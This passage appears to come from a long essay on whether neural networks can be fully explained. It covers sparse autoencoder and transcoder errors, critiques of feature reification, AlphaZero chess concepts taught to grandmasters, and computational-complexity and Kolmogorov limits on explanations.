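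A bigger transcoder may not remove all the errors, as it gradually would if they consisted only of rare concepts that the smaller one had no room for. Engels and colleagues had already found a reason for doubt in sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, two families of models that anyone can download. They could predict about half of the error from the original activations with a simple linear formula. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, so long as the number of active features stayed the same. Bigger autoencoders also made large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

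Feeding an autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model makes its predictions worse, and the nonlinear error contributed to this damage in proportion to its size. But Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error noticeably by using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers. It therefore looks more like a limit of using one kind of tool one layer at a time than like something in the model that no tool could reach.

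In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help people do anything they couldn't do more simply. They tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks.

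Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on the new tricks. The reconstruction had apparently lost information about harmful intent. This is a weakness of autoencoders, but the ordinary probe had easily found the information that the autoencoder missed.

The probe is limited too, because someone has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. Autoencoders were supposed to reveal concepts nobody had thought of, and they did so once in the project. They exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets, that a probe could have mistaken for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues think they could have found these without autoencoders, given more time. They doubted that autoencoders would transform the field, were unsure whether a model has a set of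 "true concepts" to find, and made autoencoder research a lower priority.

By December 2025 the team had changed its aims more generally. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where researchers can measure their progress on a practical task. Nanda (2025), who had led the work on grokking, supports the change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. The decision shows that experts found complete explanations a poor use of their time in 2025, but Smith and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

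### Whether the remainder is shrinking

Researchers often judge attribution graphs by a replacement score, roughly the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error node. This score is stricter than completeness because errors compound over successive steps. If a tenth of the influence came from errors at every step, only about 59% would be left after five steps.

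| Work | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025 (one representative graph) | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, March 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, November 2026 (average of 100 prompts) | another model | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The figures don't form a trend, because they come from different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents free software for making the graphs, has the highest scores, but for two small models. The fairest comparison is within a single study, such as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which changes how a transcoder divides its active features between layers. With the same number of active features, its method had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a separate transcoder at each layer, and completeness of 0.902, compared with 0.894. The tools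 are improving in small steps, but nobody has shown that they are catching up with the largest models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of a Gemma model, changing only the random starting numbers. They reasoned that a real feature should appear in both. About 9,800 features did when each transcoder had 32,000, but only about 22,000 did when each had a million. For most transcoder sizes, more than half of the recurring features were close copies of single neurons, which transcoders were meant to improve on.

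Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a small correction to their output. This matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although it reproduced the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently has no effect on what the model writes. A reconstruction error of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the model's behaviour is unexplained, and the unexplained share could be smaller or larger.

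These results are still consistent with superposition. A neuron's strongest responses were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker responses still mixed several things. Transcoders were also much better at picking out very specific patterns. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

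In May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary language, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research. These descriptions are much quicker to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. But Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was also easy to read, and it didn't match how the model added the numbers, so researchers will have to check these descriptions against interventions too.

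### Whether features are real

In *Reify This* (June 2026), Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht accuse the whole field of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare the mistake to one from the history of intelligence testing. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, a technique that reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying numbers. They took one of these numbers to be a real thing in people's heads, general intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the technique will produce such a number from any data, even measurements of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, and that someone could then make up a story about what it meant.

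Recht's summary of the essay, *Language Models and Automated Reification*, applies this to interpretability. Spearman had to invent explanations for his factors himself, but interpretability researchers can ask a language model what theirs mean. Because the model always returns a fluent answer, the result feels like a discovery.

Like factor analysis, a sparse autoencoder returns a list of features whatever numbers it receives, though the two methods differ. In a test similar to Gould's oak trees, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that many features in one kind of transcoder had barely moved from their random starting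 directions. A feature with a plausible label and a good score may therefore not correspond to anything the model uses.

Interventions are the best reply. Researchers can turn down a feature and see what changes, which Spearman couldn't do with someone's general intelligence, and the result can prove them wrong. Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labeled the features before measuring the effects. A random change to the activations might well have spoiled Haiku's answer about Dallas, but it would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of features in Llama-3.1-8B that matched a few neurons known to take part in addition, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

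This reply is limited, because changing the activations in the direction of a feature can have the expected effect even if the model's computation doesn't divide into that feature and others like it. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, and tried several layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. They also found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all twelve. There wasn't one, although a label such as "say 'during'" suggests that there should be.

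Features also differ in how much they affect the model's behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal note from Anthropic, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help to predict whether changing the feature will steer the model. Researchers can use these connections to help identify features that have a good label but little effect.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest giving up the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does. They also point out that "feature" can mean either a pattern inside the model or what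 that pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Much of the danger of reification comes from confusing the two. After an autoencoder finds a pattern, researchers still have to show what, if anything, it stands for.

On this view, Weatherby and colleagues are right about long lists of automatically labelled features, and the tests with random models should worry anyone who relies on such lists. But they are wrong if they mean that everything found this way is only a story. Several predictions about what would happen to the poem followed from the claim that Haiku had "rabbit" available at the line break, and they came true. The claim would still hold even if a better method later replaced the rabbit features with a different set of patterns.

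### The case for explaining the whole system

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that society needs more than explanations of single outputs. They describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop a separate method for each audience and purpose. One method shows which parts of an input most influenced the output, and another shows what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Such methods can be adequate for their purpose, but they don't show how the system will behave in untested situations.

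Their main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When people stuck a label that said "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label as important would have been correct, but it wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on the label more than on the fruit. Researchers looked inside the network and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. An airport scanner that looked for weapons could have a similar weakness, with much worse results.

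Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, working out what its parts do and how they work together. They call the result a holistic explanation and distinguish it from what the field calls a global explanation. A chart of how a model's output changes on average with an applicant's age is global because it concerns the whole model, but it does not show how the model is organised. They admit that holistic explanations may take far more time and labour.

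Their argument against relying on tests alone is convincing, since no one can try every possible input. But the CLIP example supports a smaller demand than theirs. Researchers explained the mistake by finding one kind of neuron, and that explanation would be just as good if most of CLIP were never understood. Understanding the whole system would matter more to someone who had to promise that no similar surprises remained.

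Nobody has come close to a holistic explanation of a large language model. Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections between features independently of any prompt. Most of the map was hard to read, partly because millions of features share the same channels, so two features can be strongly connected in the map but never active together. The map became readable when they restricted it to addition, and that part alone contained 2,931 features in their 18-layer model.

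## Chess ideas from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

The researchers who labelled features in Claude 3.5 Haiku used words they already had, such as "rabbit" and "Texas". In *Beyond Human* (2021), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that deep networks form abstractions that people could not have formed, because humans and computing machines share no experience. She calls the two ways of abstracting incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

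One of Fazi's examples is a handwritten zero. A person sees something like an upright oval, while a network that has learned from thousands of scans detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels that no programmer would have thought to look for. Fazi regards explanation as a kind of communication, which she thinks requires shared experience. She therefore doubts projects that try to translate a network's workings into human terms, and warns that there may be nothing to translate.

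Humphreys, who defined essential opacity, had already raised a similar worry with Alvarado in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017). Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes them as asking whether some machine representations, which match no familiar concept, are "permanently unknowable".

### Lengths and theories without a common measure

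The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek mathematics. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Suppose one did, and the largest such unit fitted q times into the side and p times into the diagonal. Then p and q can't both be even, or a unit twice as large would also fit. Pythagoras' theorem gives p² = 2q², so p is even. Then p² is divisible by 4, so q must be even too, which contradicts the choice of the largest unit. But people can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is longer, and the fractions 7/5, 17/12 and 41/29 get steadily closer to its ratio to the side.

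In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the term "incommensurable" to scientific theories. Astronomers before Copernicus, for instance, counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the Earth, so no modern word means quite what they meant by "planet". A historian can still learn how they used the word. Kuhn therefore distinguished translating a term, which requires an equivalent in one's own language, from interpreting it, which requires only learning to understand it. Fazi adopts this distinction. So even if she is right that machine abstractions have no human equivalents, people might still learn them by seeing them in use, much as children learn their first language.

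Incommensurability is a much narrower claim than Harman's withdrawal, which applies to hammers and cotton too. It concerns a mismatch between two kinds of mind (if a network counts as one), and a second network might share all of the first one's concepts. Experiments can also provide evidence about it. If people learned a concept that a machine had developed without them, the mismatch would be at most partial.

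### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Fazi opens her article with a close relative, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go the same way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though networks trained this way might seem the most likely to have concepts foreign to people. This is strong evidence against a complete mismatch between the network's concepts and human ones, but a search for human concepts can't find any others.

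Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the others. AlphaZero combines a network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves are promising, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, such as more active pieces, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a worse line. They then looked for a list of numbers v that solves this problem:

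minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The reading for the concept is v · z, a weighted sum like the readings for carrot and rabbit. At every step, it must be at least as high in the preferred line as in the worse one. If the better line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The term ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the numbers in v, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. Some further condition has to exclude the useless solution in which all of them are zero. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations, so a direction could easily fit one pair of lines by chance. To reduce this risk, they added other worse lines that branched off at later moves.

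*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, tested the method on concepts that people already knew. For themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles, the inequalities held in about 92% of new cases. The network also solved more puzzles on a theme when the researchers pushed its activations along one of the better directions, so the direction affected its play.

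Schut and colleagues then filtered the new candidates twice. They first tried to teach each concept to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same best move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the student on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. For the concepts they show, the student learned more from these positions than from random ones, and after 50 passes through a small set it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training.

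This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their choice of a student that did not yet know the concept, so it does not mean that most of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable. Some of the candidates were also familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They extracted the main patterns of activation from each set and tried to rebuild v from them:

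novelty of v = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. But the novelty score depends on human games, and a grandmaster might well understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

### Four players before and after

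The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the scores were published without names. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

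| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample is small. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. The standard error can't be right, because the split and average imply one of at least 0.3. The results still suggest that the players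 learned, but much less decisively than the reported error implies.

A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group. Schut and colleagues compared the student network's progress with what it learned from random positions, but they made no such comparison for the players. Grandmasters who had just seen a dozen strange moves may have started looking for more of them. The researchers admit this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but testing a second group that had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have provided far better evidence. The researchers also divided the puzzles at random between the first and last rounds, so one may have been harder than the other.

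The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the last round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, and the researchers marked these answers wrong. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

### Using an idea without being able to state it

In one of the first-round puzzles, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the black pawn is now on h6 and the black king is weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas White would be lost without the pawn on h6.

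After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. So people can give reasons for a particular move even if they missed it.

The idea the puzzles shared was harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often while improving one's own pieces, but they admit this may not capture it fully. They also compared its direction with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. They think a truly new concept may need a new word.

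The players may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody can define, as native speakers use grammar rules they can't state. That is a real form of understanding, since it helps them with positions they haven't seen. But they can teach it only through more examples, and they can't easily check that they have learned AlphaZero's concept and not a similar one. Two different concepts can give the same answers to four puzzles, just as the counting and comparing networks gave the same outputs for four inputs.

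Another concept was to value space above material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a last-round puzzle, because Black seemed able to stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player did not learn the concept and might have needed more examples. The mistake seems to come more from long-standing habit than from the concept being alien, since the player already knew what space and material were.

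If at least one of the concepts was both new and learned, then people can learn some of what a machine has discovered for itself. But the study can't show that they can learn all of it, because the first filter was designed to remove concepts that even another network couldn't learn. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction. And part of AlphaZero's strength comes from calculating far more continuations than a person can, which examples can't teach.

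Fazi could reply that chess is an unusually easy case, because the players and the program share a board, rules and an aim. This is a reasonable point about medicine or law, where people may not even agree on what a good answer is, but it is a weaker defence of her opening example, Go, which also has a board, rules and an aim.

Ratti argues that people often don't need this kind of transfer. A model that sorts tumours may be too complex for biologists to turn into an account of how cancer develops, but they can check its classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements. Chess players can likewise test a move by analysing what follows. Such checks are enough for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but not for learning from it.

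Physicists have also tried to learn from machines. Krenn and Champion (2026) describe programs that designed experiments no physicist had been able to find, including ways to produce complex quantum entanglement. Laboratories have built many of these experiments. Krenn and Champion argue that a solution to a problem people couldn't solve must contain new ideas. That seems too strong, because a program might find a design by trying a huge number of combinations, and the design might teach nothing about the next problem. But physicists start with an advantage over Schut and colleagues, because the design of an experiment is already in a form they can read and build.

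### One world or three

In 2024 Fazi extended her view to large language models, arguing that they build a world of their own out of relations between words rather than referring to the world people live in. Denson objected in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), using an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. People can recognise something as a language only if they can interpret a good deal of it, so the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. When users say that a chatbot has hallucinated (made something up), they assume that most of its other sentences are about things they know too.

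Fazi replied the same year, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, that hallucinations are errors only from a human point of view. The model generates likely text in the same way whether or not the text is true. She proposes three worlds, one for people, one for machines and a third that they share. She also holds that incommensurable things can still be compared. Kuhn came to think that incommensurability affects particular groups of terms rather than whole languages, and Feyerabend thought practice and immersion could overcome failures of translation.

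Denson makes a good case that people and chatbots share a language, but this doesn't settle whether people can understand what happens inside the model. He accepts that no translation exists between words and the lists of numbers a model computes with. Interventions such as swapping Haiku's Texas features for California ones are better evidence on that question, because they would be unlikely to work if nothing inside the model corresponded to human categories.

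Fazi's reply makes her position more believable but weakens the case that opacity is permanent. If the mismatch affects only some concepts and practice can overcome it, researchers have to find out which concepts people can learn and how long it takes. Showing that a representation is permanently unknowable would require explaining why no amount of practice could teach it. A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept wouldn't be enough, since the grandmasters had only four examples of each concept and limited time to study them.

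## Finding the smallest explanation, and what can be proved to be hard

Harman's case for permanent opacity depends on withdrawn objects, and Fazi's depends on alien concepts. Computer scientists have a case without either idea, in which they define precisely what counts as an explanation, then prove that finding one can take impossibly long or that no short one exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the idea of a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. In one of their examples, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about the paper could have saved it. For a model M, an input x and a set S of positions in x:

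S is a sufficient reason for M(x) if M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S.

Suppose that Ana and Ben vote for a proposal, Cara votes against it, and the majority wins. The input is (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. There are eight sets of votes to check:

| Votes held fixed | Could other votes reverse the result? |
|---|---|
| none | yes, (0, 0, 0) |
| Ana | yes, (1, 0, 0) |
| Ben | yes, (0, 1, 0) |
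| Cara | yes, (0, 0, 0) |
| Ana and Ben | no |
| Ana and Cara | yes, (1, 0, 0) |
| Ben and Cara | yes, (0, 1, 0) |
| all three | no |

The smallest sufficient reason is Ana's and Ben's votes. Cara's vote went into the count, but it couldn't have changed the result.

Each extra voter doubles the number of sets. With 300 voters there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nobody has to check them, because any 151 votes in favour guarantee a majority. Barceló and colleagues show that a similar shortcut works for every weighted vote, where the output is 1 if

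w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

The method is to rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards the actual result, then fix them in that order until even the least favourable values of the others can't reverse that result. In the example, each weight is 1 and b is −2. Fixing Ana's vote leaves a worst case of −1, and fixing Ben's as well raises it to 0, which is enough. With 300 inputs, this takes at most 300 rounds.

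Some systems have no short sufficient reasons for their outputs. The counting network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so changing either input reverses the output. If a network had 300 inputs and output 1 whenever an odd number of them were on, the only sufficient reason for any output would be the values of all 300 inputs, even though one sentence describes everything the network does.

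### Why networks are harder than votes

Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an easy way of finding one that works in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. With coNP-complete problems it is a counterexample that is easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

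| Question | Weighted vote | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a 1? | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

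Sufficient reasons are hard to check in networks because hidden units can compute logical operations. In the counting network, h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it computes "not". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula. A fast way of checking sufficient reasons in every network would therefore also be a fast way of telling whether any given formula is true in all cases, which is a famously hard problem. Finding the smallest reason adds a second search, over candidate sets that each need their own check.

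Decision trees show why computational hardness should not be equated with opacity. People regard small trees as the standard example of a transparent model, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees in general. Anyone can still get a sufficient reason by reading off the conditions on the path the input took through the tree, though it may not be the smallest one.

An applicant rarely needs the smallest explanation. Suppose a committee's chair has two votes and its two other members have one each. A motion needs two votes to pass, and everyone votes for it. The two members' votes are a sufficient reason for the result, and would not be sufficient if either were left out. The chair's vote alone is a shorter reason, but the longer one is just as true. Barceló and colleagues claim only to have compared a formal version of interpretability with common opinion, not to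 have captured what people mean by the word.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

A sufficient reason concerns only the inputs, not the steps between them and the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if the network gives the same output when only those neurons are left on. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the same circuit must work for every possible input.

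Finding the smallest circuit remains hard in shallower networks, and accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help. Under the usual assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and methods that may occasionally be wrong face the same limit. Adolfi and colleagues also strengthened the result about sufficient reasons, showing that finding a small one is hard even in networks with one hidden layer.

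Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier problem, which is to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. If you switch off a network's neurons one by one until none are left, and the empty network gives a different answer from the full one, the answer must have changed at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and at least one of them is necessary to it. Such a circuit may include many unnecessary neurons, but a computer can find one quickly. They think this explains the mixed record of a popular search method by Conmy and colleagues, which goes through a network's parts one at a time and removes each part if the behaviour hardly changes without it. The method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but researchers often hope for minimal ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades, from quasi-minimal circuits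 to the smallest possible.

These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, but the hard networks might be artificial ones that encode a difficult logical formula. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Because the single-input question about circuits is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem and use software that often solves such problems quickly.

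Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they say the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't behave like the full network on new inputs. This is a reason for caution, though a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Another way round the difficulty is to avoid searching through subsets of hidden units. The researchers who studied the network that added modulo 113 instead worked out its method from waves in the weights.

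### Two circuits that give the same answers

A search for the smallest circuit can also have more than one correct result. The counting network (h1 and h2) and the comparing network (g1 and g2) can be combined into one:

output = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(g1 + g2)

The output counts as on if it is above ¼, so the combined network, like each of its halves, is on when exactly one input is on. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four hidden units to keep, and six of them give all four right answers. The two smallest sets that work are {h1, h2}, which counts how many inputs are on, and {g1, g2}, which compares the inputs, and they have no unit in common.

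Which circuit a researcher finds can depend on where the search begins. Trying to switch off g1 and g2 first leads to the counting circuit, while starting with h1 and h2 leads to the comparing circuit. A different test, switching off each unit by itself in the full network, identifies only h2, because no other single loss causes a mistake. Yet h2 on its own never turns the output on.

More inputs help to resolve the ambiguity. For (0.5, 0.5), the full network and the counting circuit are on, but the comparing circuit is off. For (2, 0), the full network and the comparing circuit are on, but the counting circuit is off. So neither circuit matches the network everywhere, and the right explanation is that the network counts, compares and adds the results. There is a fact about how this network works, and anyone with full technical access can find it. The ambiguity came from asking for the smallest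 part that gets four answers right.

Researchers have the same problem with language models, on a larger scale. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that the greatest challenge for circuit discovery may be that different analyses yield different circuits for the same behaviour. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which the circuits found by one common method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Unless the model handles the paraphrases differently, such changes come from the method. Other researchers have used formal verification to guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. That makes the circuit more trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that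 would also pass.

### How many functions have short descriptions

The results about searching leave open whether a short explanation exists. A counting argument shows that most functions don't have one. Five inputs that are each 0 or 1 have 32 combinations, and a function can give each combination a 0 or a 1, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, functions. There are only 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Even if each described a different function, more than 99.9% of the functions would have no description that short.

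Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this kind of counting and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than a model must differ from the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would be a short program for the model, so the model would not be complex. The theorem doesn't establish how often the two differ, and an explanation that is wrong about one input in a billion could still be very useful. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to be accurate for one region of inputs.

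The counting argument applies to most functions, but training doesn't pick functions at random. Writing out all 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, but "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes one line. If the table had been random, the training answers would not have helped the network predict the rest. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence that a network has learned something with a description much shorter than the full table.

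A description shorter than the table may still be too long for a person to read. The 100 billion weights of a language model are an extremely compact description of how it would respond to every possible prompt, but nobody can read them. We cannot tell from the counting argument whether a description of a few pages also exists.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to rule out short explanations where the task itself is complex. They prove that four things can't go together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that someone could calculate the probability of every possible output from the explanation, as precisely as they liked. Let x be the input, y the right answer, Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives it, and ℓ the length of the explanation in bits. Leaving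 out a constant:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2·log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x)

Here C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The inequality holds because someone who has the explanation can write y in a code that assigns short codewords to likely answers. The explanation and the codeword together describe y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of its shortest description. Suppose the shortest description of an answer is 1,000 bits long and the model gives that answer a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The explanation then needs about 780 bits, or roughly 110 characters of plain text.

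That isn't much. C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the answer, because anyone can describe an answer by writing it out. The minimum could be substantial for a long essay or a detailed image, but it is practically zero for a yes-or-no decision about a loan, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short and completely faithful explanation of that decision. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the network's internal values as part of its output. The minimum may then be far higher, but only for someone who wants an explanation that reproduces all of those values.

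Suzuki and Wang also admit that the problem would disappear if a short program could do the task well. They think this is unlikely, because nobody could make computers write good text before large language models, but they call their view a hypothesis. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that rules for AI should assume explanations are always incomplete. The advice is sensible, but the theorem covers only perfect explanations and does not limit how good an imperfect one can be. The proofs about small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers had already measured the trade-off between an explanation's size and its accuracy.

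### Training that nobody can foresee

Even a short and complete description of a process may not let anyone predict what it will do. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that this is true of training. Developers have a perfect description of training, made up of the starting weights, the data and the update rule, but they still can't predict how it will go. Søgaard asked only how the data led to particular weights, while Stein and Raidl ask about anything that happens during training, including grokking.

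They compare training with complex systems in nature, such as weather and animal populations, and identify three shared properties:

- Sensitivity to the starting point. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task when its random starting weights came from one bell-shaped distribution and failed when they came from a slightly different one.
- Feedback. Each change to a weight depends on the values of the other weights, and then affects how they will change.
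- Sensitivity to the data. In another experiment, a change to a single training image, too small for people to see, reversed the network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images.

A one-line formula from population biology shows how little a perfect description may help. Let xₙ be the size of a population in year n, as a fraction of the maximum:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

A population that starts at 0.51 is 0.530 after ten years, but one that starts at 0.52 is 0.996, which nobody could guess by looking at the formula.

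Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from a lack of access or the limits of human minds. Since nobody could remove the three properties without changing how networks learn, some of this opacity "may be irreducible". They suspect it might be unrealistic to hope to reduce it except by building interpretable systems from the start.

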